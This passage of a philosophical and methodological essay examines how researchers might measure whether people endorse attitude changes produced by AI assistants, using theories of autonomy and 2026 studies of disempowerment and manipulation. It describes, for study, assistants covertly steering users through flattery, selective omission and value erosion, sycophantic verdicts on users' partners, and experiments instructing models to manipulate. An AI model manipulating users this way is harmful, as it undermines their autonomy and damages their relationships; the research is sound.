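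Bramble doubts both suggestions. He doesn't think a series of paired comparisons could produce a reasonably detailed ranking of someone's possible lives. He also thinks a person's preferences about her actual life aren't well informed if she knows little about the other lives she might have led. Version C is a problem for assessing a life by itself, as it is for Heathwood's view, because the assistant may have worn away the desires that losing her brother would frustrate.

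A judge who compares lives in pairs also needs a rule for combining the results. Campbell gives a life two points for each comparison it wins, one for each that is too close to call, and none for each it loses. Suppose a judge can't separate life X from life Y, or Y from Z, but clearly rates X above Z. X scores three points, Y two and Z one. Without Z, X and Y would have tied with one point each, so whether X ranks above Y depends on which other lives the judge considers. Campbell assumes that each life contains a definite amount of satisfaction, so on his view the comparison with Z may help reveal a small difference between X and Y. But if one life is better than another only because an informed person would prefer it, there may be no such difference to reveal.

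### Comparing two nearby attitudes

An endorsement test doesn't require ranking lives. Maya could compare wanting never to see her brother with wanting to see him only at family gatherings. She has already spent months seeing a lot of him and weeks avoiding him, so she can draw on experience for both. She can appreciate either option without forgetting the other or having a different personality. The objections from Sobel and Rosati therefore have much less force here. She mainly lacks information about the loans, which an ordinary person can take in.

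Velleman's objection still applies, because even the ice cream test, which Sobel uses as a model of fair idealization, is sensitive to order and presentation. Campbell suggests that a flavour may seem worse after mint chocolate chip than after Lima Bean Delight, and that a name like Calorie Lover's Chocolate may stop someone from fully enjoying the taste. Similarly, Maya might react differently to her brother's repayments if she heard about them just after remembering that he missed her wedding. If her preference changed with the order, there would be no obvious reason to treat either answer as the informed one.

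The two attitudes may also differ more than they seem to. Seeing her brother twice a year and never seeing him might feel much the same to Maya this winter, but over ten years the first could lead to a reconciliation and the second to missing his funeral. She can't compare those outcomes by remembering a few weeks apart from him.

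## What each theory tells a researcher to measure

A researcher who wants to know whether people endorse a change in their attitudes has to decide what to ask, when to ask it, and what to tell people first. Hierarchical theories suggest asking people whether they want the new attitude to guide them. Christman's theory suggests first showing them how they came to have it. Full-information theories suggest giving them the relevant facts and asking which attitude they would want for themselves. The same person may answer these questions differently on the same day, so the researcher should choose among them before collecting any data.

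These measures apply only to attitudes that have changed, so the researcher needs ratings from before and after the conversations. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100. A belief counts as flipped if someone crosses 50 in the direction the AI was pushing, and as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned that way moves further. This is convenient, but it misses some large changes. If Maya's agreement with "my brother treats me fairly" fell from 95 to 55, her belief wouldn't count as flipped. A study of endorsement would probably do better to require a minimum shift, say 15 points, and to include a comparison group with no AI conversations, since some ratings drift anyway.

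The researcher also has to describe the attitude precisely. "You want to see less of your brother than you did in March" describes one desire, which Maya can accept or reject. "Your feelings about your family have changed" covers several attitudes, and she may endorse only some of them.

### Asking whether people want the attitude to guide them

The present-endorsement measure follows Frankfurt most closely. The researcher describes the desire to Maya and asks, "When you decide whether to see your brother, do you want this desire to be what moves you?" She can answer yes, no, "it doesn't matter to me" or "I haven't made up my mind", and only a yes counts as a pass. The researcher asks a few days after the last conversation and tells her nothing new about her brother or the assistant. Asking again a month later checks for the wavering that Frankfurt's later conditions exclude.

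Slightly different questions would measure attitudes that are not quite second-order volitions. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, distinguish liking something from liking the fact that one likes it. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure. People can also have preferences about their future preferences. One of the two researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A man can be embarrassed by his love of soap operas, hope to keep it all his life, and still have a second-order volition that it not move him to watch tonight, because he has work to do.

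A researcher following Watson would instead ask Maya, when she is calm, whether she thinks seeing less of her brother is worth doing. A researcher following Bratman would ask whether she has a plan or policy that gives this desire weight. Ruth, who wanted to send an angry email, would answer differently from one question to the next, and averaging her answers would produce a middling score that matches none of the theories. It is better to pick one question in advance or report the answers separately.

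Existing questionnaires may measure a feeling instead of an endorsement. In *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021) studied nudges, which steer people's choices through small changes in how options are presented. Their autonomy scale includes the statement "I feel that my choice is definitely an expression of myself." The woman who has been impatient for forty years might agree with this statement about her latest interruption and still wish she had kept quiet.

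Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give a more formal definition of endorsement. They write $\tau$ for the whole course of a person's interaction with an AI system and $\theta_T$ for her preferences at the end of it. Her dissatisfaction, $D_{\text{refl}}$, is high if she would by then prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. The interaction meets their condition of "reflective endorsement" if

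$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the amount of dissatisfaction one is willing to tolerate. Judging from the end makes allowance for changes that feel costly at first and that people later affirm. But the judge is still the person with whatever preferences the interaction has left her, so Maya in version C would report hardly any dissatisfaction. Kanwal and Tran sensibly treat protection against manipulation as a separate requirement.

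### Showing people how the influence worked

The researcher has to write a briefing for the process-informed measure. In version B it might read: "Over six weeks, the assistant often praised you after you criticised your brother. It brought up eleven complaints about him and left out facts in his favour, including the loans he had repaid. People often don't notice omissions like these." The researcher then asks: "Now that you know this, do you reject your desire to see less of him, and want to be rid of it?"

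Christman requires only an adequate account of how the attitude arose. A workable rule is to include a fact about the brother only if the assistant's influence depended partly on hiding or distorting it. Under this rule, the briefing includes the repaid loans but leaves out the brother's secret thefts from the savings account in the other variant of the story.

The explanations that Wachner and colleagues gave of their nudges are a useful model. They told people what the nudge was, what it was for, how it worked, and that people are usually unaware of it. But an earlier study in the same line of research, *And How Would That Make You Feel?*, found that including the sentence about awareness changed how autonomous participants expected to feel when they read about a nudge. With the sentence, they expected a default nudge, in which one option is already selected, to reduce their autonomy. Without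 it, their ratings no longer differed significantly from the control group's. For a nudge that told people what most others had chosen, leaving the sentence out even raised expected autonomy above the control group's. Since a shorter briefing can be as accurate as a longer one, a researcher could write two accurate versions, assign them at random, and report how much the results differ.

The researcher needs more than one question to score alienation, because Christman defines it as both a feeling and a judgement. The researcher could ask Maya whether the desire feels like an outside constraint and, separately, whether she wants to be rid of it. Since Christman requires sustained reflection under varied conditions, Maya should answer on several days, perhaps three, and fail only if she says yes to both questions on at least two of them. Quante complains that Christman never says how deep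 the alienation must be, so the researcher also has to decide where to put the cut-off. If "I'd rather not have this desire" is enough to fail, much ordinary regret will count as a loss of autonomy.

The researcher also needs a separate question about the process. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), his reply to Mele, Christman acknowledges that he might love being able to play the piano but hate the methods of the crotchety teacher who taught him. Maya could likewise object strongly to the flattery and still keep the desire. To apply Christman's 1991 test, the researcher would ask whether Maya would have tried to stop the process if she had understood it at the time.

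Some people may react badly to any detailed account of how a machine influenced them, so the researcher should give an equally detailed briefing to people whose assistant was honest, as in version A. The briefing may also change the attitude itself. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) found that exposing an AI's manipulative tactics during a conversation reduced the shift in people's beliefs by 78%. A briefing given afterwards may do less, but Maya's desire will still have changed slightly from the day before by the time she answers.

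### Why a neutral answer fails one measure and passes another

Suppose Samir has spent a month asking an assistant for recipes and has come to prefer food with less salt. When a researcher asks whether he wants this preference to guide him, he says it doesn't matter to him. He then learns that the assistant kept choosing low-salt recipes without telling him, and he doesn't mind that either.

Samir fails the present-endorsement measure because endorsement in Frankfurt's sense means preferring to be moved by a desire, and he has no such preference. He passes the process-informed measure because Christman requires only that a person not repudiate the attitude. Christman set this lower threshold so that traits people don't approve of could still count as their own, but traits they don't care about also meet it.

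If a study covers many small preferences like Samir's, the process-informed measure may have the higher pass rate. A careless reader could conclude that people liked the change better once they knew how the assistant had caused it, when they never cared much either way.

A researcher who offers both "it doesn't matter to me" and "I haven't made up my mind" as answers can distinguish indifference from an open question. Quante warns against confusing an open question with ambivalence, in which a person reaches conflicting verdicts. Ambivalence is more likely to show when the researcher asks again, because an ambivalent person may give a firm yes on Monday and a firm no on Thursday.

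### Supplying the facts

For the full-information measure, the researcher shows Maya the loan payments, her brother's messages, and what other relatives say about him, and asks: "Imagine going back to your ordinary life, where you will forget some of this. Which would you want yourself to want: to stop seeing him, to see him only at family gatherings, or to see him as often as you did in March?" She passes if she picks the attitude she now has. The question mentions her ordinary life because Railton's adviser chooses for the actual person in her actual position.

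A researcher following Brandt would instead have Maya go over the same facts on several occasions, without praise or evaluative language, and then check whether she still had the desire. Her opinion of the desire wouldn't affect the score. Leo, who can't leave food on his plate, would pass this version of the test, but he might fail if the researcher asked him which desire he would want for himself.

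Someone has to select the facts. Maya and her brother could each nominate some, the researcher could add records neither mentioned, and Maya could ask for anything else. Velleman's objection about presentation is a good reason to vary the order and framing of the facts, and to treat her answer as clear only if it stays the same. If words can't convey what an option is like, she could try it for a few weeks. All this takes time, and she will still know far less than Railton's adviser. The researcher should normally use this measure last, because Maya can't unlearn what she has read. Some participants could receive the facts without the briefing on the process, so that the researcher can compare the effects of the facts and the briefing.

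Even the conditions for reflection are open to dispute. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that requirements such as full information, rational reflection and plenty of time are themselves preferences about which of one's preferences should count. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. They may be unwise to trust what they think during an argument, for example, but a researcher who accepts only calm answers assumes that they are. Asking participants in advance when they trust their own judgement would help.

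| Measure | Who judges | When | Knowing what | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present endorsement | The person, by her current desires, values or plans | A few days after the influence and again a month later, before any briefing | Only what she already believes | That her beliefs are true, or that the influence left her standards alone |
| Process-informed | The person, by her current commitments | After the briefing, on several different days | How the attitude arose, including any facts the influence hid | That the attitude is good for her, or that the influence didn't shape the values she judges by |
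| Full-information | The person, standing in for an ideal adviser | After she has had time to take in the facts and, where possible, try the options | As many relevant facts as the researcher can supply | That the attitude is her own, that the process was acceptable, or that an ideal adviser would agree |

### Preferences about how preferences change

People can also say in advance how they want their attitudes to change. Franklin and colleagues introduced the term "preference-change preferences" for people's preferences about how their preferences form. Two people might both be glad that they came to like jazz, but one might object that a music service got her to like it by playing it whenever she was lonely.

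Ashton and Franklin applied the idea to recommender systems. Other researchers had proposed systems that have no incentive to shift users' preferences, or that are penalized for shifting them unnaturally. Ashton and Franklin object that these proposals ignore whether users welcome a shift. They suggest that a system able to predict how a recommendation would change a user should ask her permission first, much as film classifications warn viewers before they watch. They concede that this would not rule out manipulation, because a system could first change what kinds of change a person accepts and then obtain her permission honestly.

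In a study of AI influence, the researcher could ask participants before the first conversation which methods of influence they would accept. Maya might say that she would accept hearing facts on both sides, or a challenge to her values if the assistant told her what it was doing, but not flattery or selective facts. Afterwards, the researcher compares her list with the transcripts. This is useful for version C because she made the list before the assistant changed her values. She also doesn't have to judge the outcome in advance, since she can accept the methods without knowing where they will lead.

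Earlier influences may have shaped a list made in advance, and people can be poor judges of how a method will affect them. In the last of Wachner and colleagues' studies, with 1,322 participants, some people imagined an online form that asked them to do a longer questionnaire, with "yes" already selected. They expected this to reduce their autonomy, but only if the researchers explained the nudge. Others faced the choice for real and reported no loss of autonomy, whether or not they read the explanation. Perhaps people worry too much about nudges, or perhaps a scale of felt autonomy is not sensitive enough to detect the harm. The choice also concerned only five minutes of extra work, so the result may not apply to something as serious as losing a brother.

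### Two hundred changed minds

In this invented example, a researcher finds 200 people who changed a desire after talking to an assistant and applies the measures to each of them in the order above.

| Present endorsement | Process-informed | Full-information | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | 80 |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | 20 |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | 15 |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | 35 |
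| Fail | Pass | Pass | 10 |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | 10 |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | 10 |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | 20 |

The pass rate is 75% for present endorsement (150 people), 60% for the process-informed measure (120 people) and 57.5% for the full-information measure (115 people). 80 people (40%) pass all three, and 180 (90%) pass at least one. The reported share of people who "endorse" the change could therefore be almost any figure between 40% and 90%, depending on the definition.

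Both measures are needed even though the process-informed and full-information rates are close, because 55 people pass one and fail the other. Thirty of them don't reject the desire after learning how it arose but wouldn't want it for themselves once they have the facts, much like the climber with an undiagnosed heart condition. The other 25 reject the desire after learning how it arose but would want it once they have the facts, like Maya when her brother is secretly stealing from her.

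Of the 120 people who pass the process-informed measure, 20 fail the present-endorsement measure. Some may be indifferent, like Samir, and others may mildly dislike the new desire without being alienated from it.

Of the 150 people who endorse the desire at first, 50 repudiate it after the briefing, and they are the most interesting group.

On Frankfurt's account, the desire was these people's own when they first answered. If they no longer want it to move them after the briefing, it stops being theirs at that point, but this doesn't show that their earlier endorsement was mistaken. Watson and Bratman would say the same if the briefing changed what they value or plan. If it didn't, the desire may still fit their values or plans even though they now dislike having it. On Dworkin's early account, their first endorsement doesn't count if manipulation produced it. Whether it did depends on how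 the assistant acted, and their anger is at most evidence of manipulation.

On Christman's 2009 test, the desire was not their own even before the briefing because, as the briefing showed, they would have repudiated it if they had reflected on its history. This verdict assumes that the desire reflects a basic commitment and that nothing distorted their reflection. Frankfurt and Christman therefore disagree about whether the desire was their own the day before the briefing, although both could accept everything the 50 people say.

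Mele would want a researcher to check the transcripts for signs that the assistant bypassed these people's capacities for control over their mental lives. Bypassing would count against their autonomy, subject to his other conditions. If the assistant persuaded them fairly and they simply resent that a machine changed their minds, their repudiation doesn't show that they lacked autonomy.

A full-information theorist would split the group. The 15 who pass on full information have a desire that is probably good for them, so it may be a pity if they drop it because of where it came from. There is some evidence that the change wasn't good for the other 35. The theorist would also worry about the 20 people who pass both other measures but fail on full information, even though none of them complains.

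How much of this is due to the assistant's methods depends on the comparison group. Suppose that 20% of present endorsers whose assistant was honest also repudiate their new desire after a briefing. If the two groups are otherwise alike, we would expect about 30 of the 150 to do so even with an honest assistant. Only about 20 of the 50 repudiations would then be due to the assistant's misconduct, and the researcher couldn't tell which ones.

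The 100 people who pass both measures may not all be autonomous either. Some may be like Maya in version C, who doesn't mind how she got her new values because she judges the process by those values. The lists of acceptable methods that people made before the conversations could help identify these cases.

### Extending the measures to beliefs

The example covers only desires, but AI conversations often change beliefs. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman left open whether his model applies to how beliefs form. In his 1993 reply to Mele, he called his focus on desires too inflexible and hoped that the model would also apply to values, character traits and many other cognitive and psychological states.

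Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, explain why Frankfurt's account is hard to extend to beliefs. On the extended account, a belief would be a person's own if she wants to have it and wants it to guide what she does, which they think sounds more like wishful thinking. Maya may want very much to believe that her brother is honest, but this doesn't make the belief her own. Bratman's account does better when they extend it, so that a belief is a person's own if she has a policy of treating what she believes as a reason.

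This suggests that, to measure present endorsement, a researcher could ask Maya whether, in deciding what to do, she is prepared to rely on her belief that her brother exploits her. Asking "Do you think it is true that your brother exploits you?" would be almost pointless, since anyone with that belief will say yes. People can sometimes believe something without relying on it, as when a juror believes that the defendant has a criminal record but sets this aside because the judge has ruled the evidence inadmissible.

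Sayre-McCord and Smith propose that a belief is someone's own if it is robust, meaning that it would stay much the same through new experience, information and reflection. In their example, a mother is certain that her son is a responsible supermarket employee, and nothing she hears would change her mind. She also thinks that the Sydney Swans are the strongest Australian Rules football team, but readily gives this up when the evidence changes. Her belief about her son is therefore more her own, although it is less rational. Sayre-McCord and Smith accept this result because they think that whether a belief is someone's own has no bearing on whether she ought to hold it. They note that brainwashing can also make a belief robust.

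Beliefs therefore need a separate score for evidence. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses Jon Elster's suggestion that autonomy is for desires what judgement is for belief. On Elster's view, a rational belief must be grounded in the available evidence and consistent with the person's other beliefs. A researcher who asks only whether people stand by a new belief will miss whether it is grounded in evidence, and will give the supermarket employee's mother the highest score.

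The process-informed measure also needs different scoring for beliefs than for desires. When Maya learns that the assistant showed her only one side, she may sensibly say that she no longer knows whether her brother exploits her. A neutral answer like this counts as a pass for a desire, but for a belief it has to count as a fail, because it means she has given the belief up. A fail does not show that the belief is false, since her brother may in fact have been stealing from her.

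For the full-information measure, the researcher should ask Maya what she now thinks happened, rather than which belief she would want, because she might prefer a comforting one. The researcher should then check her answer against the evidence. This requires someone other than Maya to judge what the evidence supports, a responsibility that the measures for desires mostly avoid.

### From actual answers to hypothetical reflection

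Christman's test concerns what a person would conclude after sustained reflection, and Railton's concerns what a fully informed version of her would want. A questionnaire records only what she said on a certain day, after reading certain pages, so her answer is only evidence, though possibly good evidence, about those hypothetical judgments.

Christman admitted in 1993 that hypothetical conditions are "notoriously problematic", because irrelevant and accidental factors could affect the imagined outcome. Such factors also affect real interviews. Maya might repudiate her desire because her brother called that morning to wish her a happy birthday, or keep it because she finds the interviewer patronizing.

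Repeating the question helps to some extent. Suppose Maya would repudiate the desire on 70% of the days on which someone might ask her, and that we treat this as her settled verdict. A single interview gets it right with a probability of 0.7. If she answers on three days and the researcher goes by the majority, the probability rises to

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

This assumes that her answers are independent, which is unlikely because she will remember what she said last time. Repetition also doesn't correct an error that affects every interview, such as a misleading briefing.

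Asking about an attitude can also change it. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them. For instance, people view a medical treatment more favourably when a researcher describes its outcomes as chances of survival rather than death, even though the probabilities are the same. This can distort a measure of present endorsement, since the researcher wants to know what Maya's attitude was before anyone asked. With the process-informed measure, the researcher is looking for a change of mind after the briefing, provided the briefing's content causes it and not its tone.

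People also misdescribe themselves. Sayre-McCord and Smith mention people who sincerely deny having the sexist or racist beliefs that their words and actions reveal, and enthusiasts who announce with each new craze that this time they won't change their minds. Behaviour is a useful check on what people say about themselves. If Maya says she has rejected her hostility towards her brother but still hasn't returned his calls three months later, her answer deserves less weight.

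Suppose 40 of 240 people with a changed desire refuse to read the briefing, and 120 of the 200 who read it pass Christman's test. There may still be a fact about how each of the 40 would react to the briefing. The true pass rate is 50% (120 of 240) if all of them would repudiate the desire, and about 67% (160 of 240) if none would. People may refuse because they already suspect what the briefing contains, so it is risky to assume they would react like the 200 who read it.

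## Which kind of endorsement AI studies measure

Three studies from 2026 examined how conversations with AI affect people's beliefs, value judgments and actions. Their measures are close to the present-endorsement and process-informed measures but don't quite match either.

### Value judgments that don't fit a person's values

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025 on Anthropic's consumer chat service to find out how often they disempower people. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are inauthentic to her values, or her actions are misaligned with her values.

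They use "values" to mean deeper principles that guide a person across many situations, not preferences about a single case. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. He knows the forest matters ecologically. While discussing it with an assistant, he gives in to pressure he doesn't notice and adopts the view that economic needs should override environmental protection. He still has his facts right, but his judgment about the forest no longer reflects what matters to him.

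This is closest to Watson's account, on which a person's settled values determine whether a desire is really hers, because Sharma and colleagues also compare a particular judgment with something more settled. They don't ask Frankfurt's question, whether the man wants his new view to move him. Unlike the later Dworkin, who focuses on a person's capacities, they look at what happens to a person, and someone can be disempowered on a particular occasion while keeping every ability to judge for himself.

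A comparison like this needs a fixed standard. In version B, Maya's values stay the same, so a rater who knew them could check whether her harsh verdict on her brother fits them. In version C, the verdict fits her current values but not the ones she had six weeks earlier. Sharma and colleagues think that people have to discover their values for themselves, so they presumably wouldn't assume her older values are the true ones. But a rater would struggle to tell from a transcript whether Maya has discovered that she values independence or has picked up that value from the assistant.

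### Rating the potential for distortion

People rarely spell out their values when they talk to an assistant, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measure the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a doctor who controls which medicines a patient can get and much of what he knows about his illness. The doctor could disempower him, but she does so only if she fails to act in what he considers his best interest.

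For value judgments, the potential arises when someone hands moral judgments to the assistant. Occasionally asking what it thinks is mild, regularly using it to settle right and wrong is moderate, and systematically relying on its moral judgment is severe. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. Over 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, because many of the results depend on whether a conversation is rated mild or moderate.

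Severe potential was rare. It appeared for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100 of the 1.5 million. It was rarer for value judgments and actions, though above one in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues looked more closely at 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments. Most often, the assistant judged someone's character, typically someone in the user's life. For example, it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them. Nearly all the users had asked for such verdicts, and few pushed back.

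Asking for verdicts is an imperfect sign of inauthentic judgment. A woman who asks the assistant every evening whether her brother is being fair may get answers she would have reached by her own values. Maya may never ask for a verdict, while the assistant weakens her loyalty through the stories it tells and the questions it chooses. The rater would probably flag the first woman's conversations and could easily miss Maya's.

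The study also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as regret or actions based on a false belief. It found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (roughly 270), but none of distorted value judgments. Sharma and colleagues warn that value judgments may still have been distorted, since people may take years to notice such a change and may not come back to tell the assistant. Version C would be especially hard to detect because Maya has nothing to regret.

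### Approval and regret

To study approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For beliefs, value judgments and actions alike, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

A thumbs up doesn't show that a user endorses a change in her attitude. Maya might click it because a reply was kind, or because it helped her word a difficult message, without realizing that her attitude to her brother had changed. On Frankfurt's account, endorsing her desire to avoid him would mean wanting that desire to move her, and nobody has asked her whether she does. She also clicks straight away, whereas Anthropic's constitution refers to what a person would endorse on reflection. The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, who may not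 be typical.

Approval was also above average where there were signs that people had adopted distorted beliefs, but well below average where there were signs of distorted value judgments or actions. The method partly explains this contrast. The rating model often identified distorted judgments and actions by the user's regret, and people who regret following an assistant's advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs up.

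In one group of about 50 cases, people sent partners, relatives or love interests messages that the assistant had written or coached, and many regretted it at once. The study's summary includes illustrative phrases, not exact quotations, such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These sound like alienation in Christman's sense, except that people were disowning an action rather than a desire or a value. The message had also often led to a quarrel or a rejection already, and some people might have been happy with it if it had been well received. To separate alienation from regret about the outcome, a researcher would have to ask people how they felt about the message before they got a reply.

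Another group of about 50 people came to believe conspiracy theories and other distorted claims with the assistant's encouragement. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most kept believing the claims, so their cases would have passed a test based on later regret. Giving them the facts, as the full-information measure would try to do, might have changed their minds.

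Developers use people's ratings in training, so it matters whether they confuse approval with endorsement. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts the replies people will prefer and which developers use to reward an assistant during training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts to elicit disempowering replies from an assistant, and for each prompt picked the reply that the preference model scored highest out of as many as 32. This did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. The model's scores therefore favored such replies less than the thumbs-up data might suggest, but didn't discourage them either.

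Other studies that Sharma and colleagues cite measure different effects. Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that people who talked to a sycophantic assistant about a real conflict became less willing to repair it. This is a change in desire much like Maya's, but an endorsement test would also measure whether those people wanted to be less forgiving. Two randomized trials from the same year, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being from sustained conversations with AI. Well-being is relevant to whether a change was good for someone, but it is a poor substitute for endorsement. For example, a woman whose brother really does exploit her may leave him and be miserable for a year without ever doubting that she was right.

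### Changed minds and small sacrifices

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine experiments by a team at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. They then either talked to the model Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or read arguments on a set of cards, and rated their view again.

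The researchers always gave the model the covert goal of moving the participant towards a particular view. In one condition they also told it to use manipulative tactics. In another they instead told it not to deceive anyone or make up false information.

The team also tested whether people would act on their final view. Participants could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser. They could also give up part of a bonus to support a campaign group, back their investment plan or try the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants didn't know this when they decided how to use their bonus.

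On public policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did and got more people to commit to the petition. In finance, they also changed more minds and got more people to stake their bonus. The results for health were weaker, and the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening views that people already leaned towards. Telling the model to manipulate made no significant difference to the outcome in most comparisons, although in the policy conversations it raised the share of replies containing a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%.

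Giving up money is better evidence that an attitude guides someone than moving a slider is. In Frankfurt's terms, it helps show a person's will, the desire that moves her to act, but not whether she wants that desire to move her. A wanton, who doesn't care which of her desires moves her, could donate part of her bonus, and so could someone who wished she were less easily talked into things.

The main text describes no question about whether participants endorsed their new views. It describes questions about whether they found the model knowledgeable, objective, repetitive or helpful, and about their trust in AI in general. These answers could be a misleading measure of endorsement, since someone may find the model helpful and still wish they weren't suddenly so keen on a risky fund.

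The count of manipulative tactics fits the theories of Mele and the early Dworkin better, because in both theories it matters how a person acquired an attitude. The DeepMind team defines manipulation as circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason, whether or not it succeeds. A second model checked the replies for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and disparaging other people. Flattery and leaving out facts aren't among the eight. In version B, the check might pick up the assistant's attacks on Maya's brother but miss its failure to mention the repaid loans.

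Finding a tactic in a conversation also doesn't show that it produced the change. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in the model's favour, while maligning others and making people doubt their surroundings correlated with more. These are only correlations, but they make it risky to infer that a person's new attitude resulted from manipulative tactics, even when the transcript is full of them. Applying Mele's or Dworkin's theory would require knowing what caused the attitude.

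The choice of comparison group also makes it harder to use these experiments as an endorsement test. The cards presented one side more favourably, so everyone got partial information, as in version B. The cards are a sensible baseline for measuring how much a chatbot adds to ordinary one-sided material. But nobody had the balanced conversation of version A, so the experiments can't show how people feel about a change of mind that came about fairly.

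### Naming the tactics during the conversation

The DISARM experiment comes closer to Christman's theory because participants learned how the assistant was trying to influence them. Smith and colleagues found that exposing manipulative tactics cut belief change by 78%. The 488 participants, all in the United States, rated how true they found eight statements, such as "Overworking can lead to better outcomes", on a scale from 0 to 100, and chose a topic from those they had rated lowest. They then sent at least seven messages to an assistant that was secretly steering them towards a harmful conclusion.

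The researchers randomly assigned 238 of the participants to use DISARM, an interface that labels manipulative replies. After the assistant's third reply, a notice warned them that it could be manipulative. From then on, tags showed which replies used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants who clicked on a reply could see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting them and what hidden motive it might serve. At the end they saw a summary of the conversation.

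The labels came from the assistant itself, which had to choose a tactic before writing each reply. Researchers studying an ordinary chatbot wouldn't have that information. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, but two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. This is a problem for the process-informed measure, because an adequate account of how an attitude arose may be difficult to write from a transcript, even for people who know what to look for.

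Without labels, average agreement with the target statement rose by 15.3 points, from about 37 to about 53. This took participants from leaning against the statement to just past the scale's midpoint, "uncertain". With labels, agreement rose by only 3.3 points. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their ratings, so people's confidence in a belief is not evidence that they know how an assistant has influenced it.

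Because the labels appeared while the influence was happening, the experiment best fits Christman's 1991 test of whether a person resisted, or would have resisted, as her attitude developed. People who saw labels could hardly avoid noticing the influence. Because the labels were assigned at random, these people's behaviour is good evidence that the others would, on average, have moved much less with labels. It is better evidence than asking people afterwards what they would have done. But the experiment doesn't identify which people would have resisted, because the changes varied widely within each group.

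Smith and colleagues also classified all 1,927 messages from the people who had labels. About 40% showed no resistance, 28% argued with what the assistant said, and under 5% challenged its motives. People who sent more messages without resistance tended to move further towards the assistant's goal. They may still have resisted in Christman's sense, because they had to send at least seven messages and could type "ok, thanks" without believing the advice.

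The experiment also resembles the 2009 test in one way, because people with labels saw the summary before they gave their final rating. A low rating might mean that someone had adopted the belief and then rejected it, or that she had never adopted it. Only in the first case could she have repudiated a changed attitude. The researchers would have needed another rating just before the summary to tell these cases apart, and the earlier labels would already have affected that rating.

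The experiment also had no group that talked to an honest assistant and received equally detailed labels. People who received labels rated the assistant worse on everything the researchers asked about, including how capable it was. Some of this may be a general loss of goodwill towards anything that comes with a warning. The experiment is also far from a full-information measure, because the labels gave no information about the topic itself. For example, people could learn from them that the assistant had appealed to a false authority, but not whether overworking pays off.

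After the final ratings, the researchers told everyone about the hidden goal and asked about the advice again. Among people without labels, the average rating for planning to act on at least some of the advice fell from 4.24 to 3.63 on a seven-point scale. This seems a small drop for people who had just learned that the assistant was trying to steer them towards something harmful. Perhaps they thought some of the advice was good anyway.

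But people can plan to follow some of the advice without standing by a new belief. The researchers asked how much the revelation had changed people's opinion of the assistant or its information, and whether the hidden goal was morally wrong. They didn't ask people to rate the original statement again. Asking the 250 people without labels to do so would have come very close to the process-informed measure for beliefs, because they had changed their minds before learning about the manipulation.

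### Judging the conversation from its end

Kanwal and Tran offer a formal framework and no experiment. Under their condition of reflective endorsement, a person's final preferences, $\theta_T$, decide whether the interaction, $\tau$, passes. We can also write $\theta_0$ for her preferences at the start. Suppose that we measure dissatisfaction from 0 to 100 and tolerate up to 20. In version C, the figures might be

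$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)=5 \quad\text{and}\quad D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_0)=80.$$

Only the figure of 5 counts, so version C passes. This is the problem of manipulated endorsement in a formal dress.

The condition specifies whose preferences count but not whose beliefs. Kanwal and Tran represent beliefs separately and don't specify how to determine a person's dissatisfaction. If Maya judges by what she believes at the end, version B probably passes too, because she doesn't know about the repaid loans. If she first gets an accurate account of the whole interaction, version B probably fails, and the condition works much like Christman's 2009 test. Version C can pass with either set of beliefs.

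Kanwal and Tran have other requirements that might exclude it. One of them, inner coherence, limits the total conflict over time between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and values. This requirement does not exclude version C, because the assistant has removed the loyalty that would have conflicted with Maya's new desire. It could even count against version A, in which honest facts may leave her torn for months.

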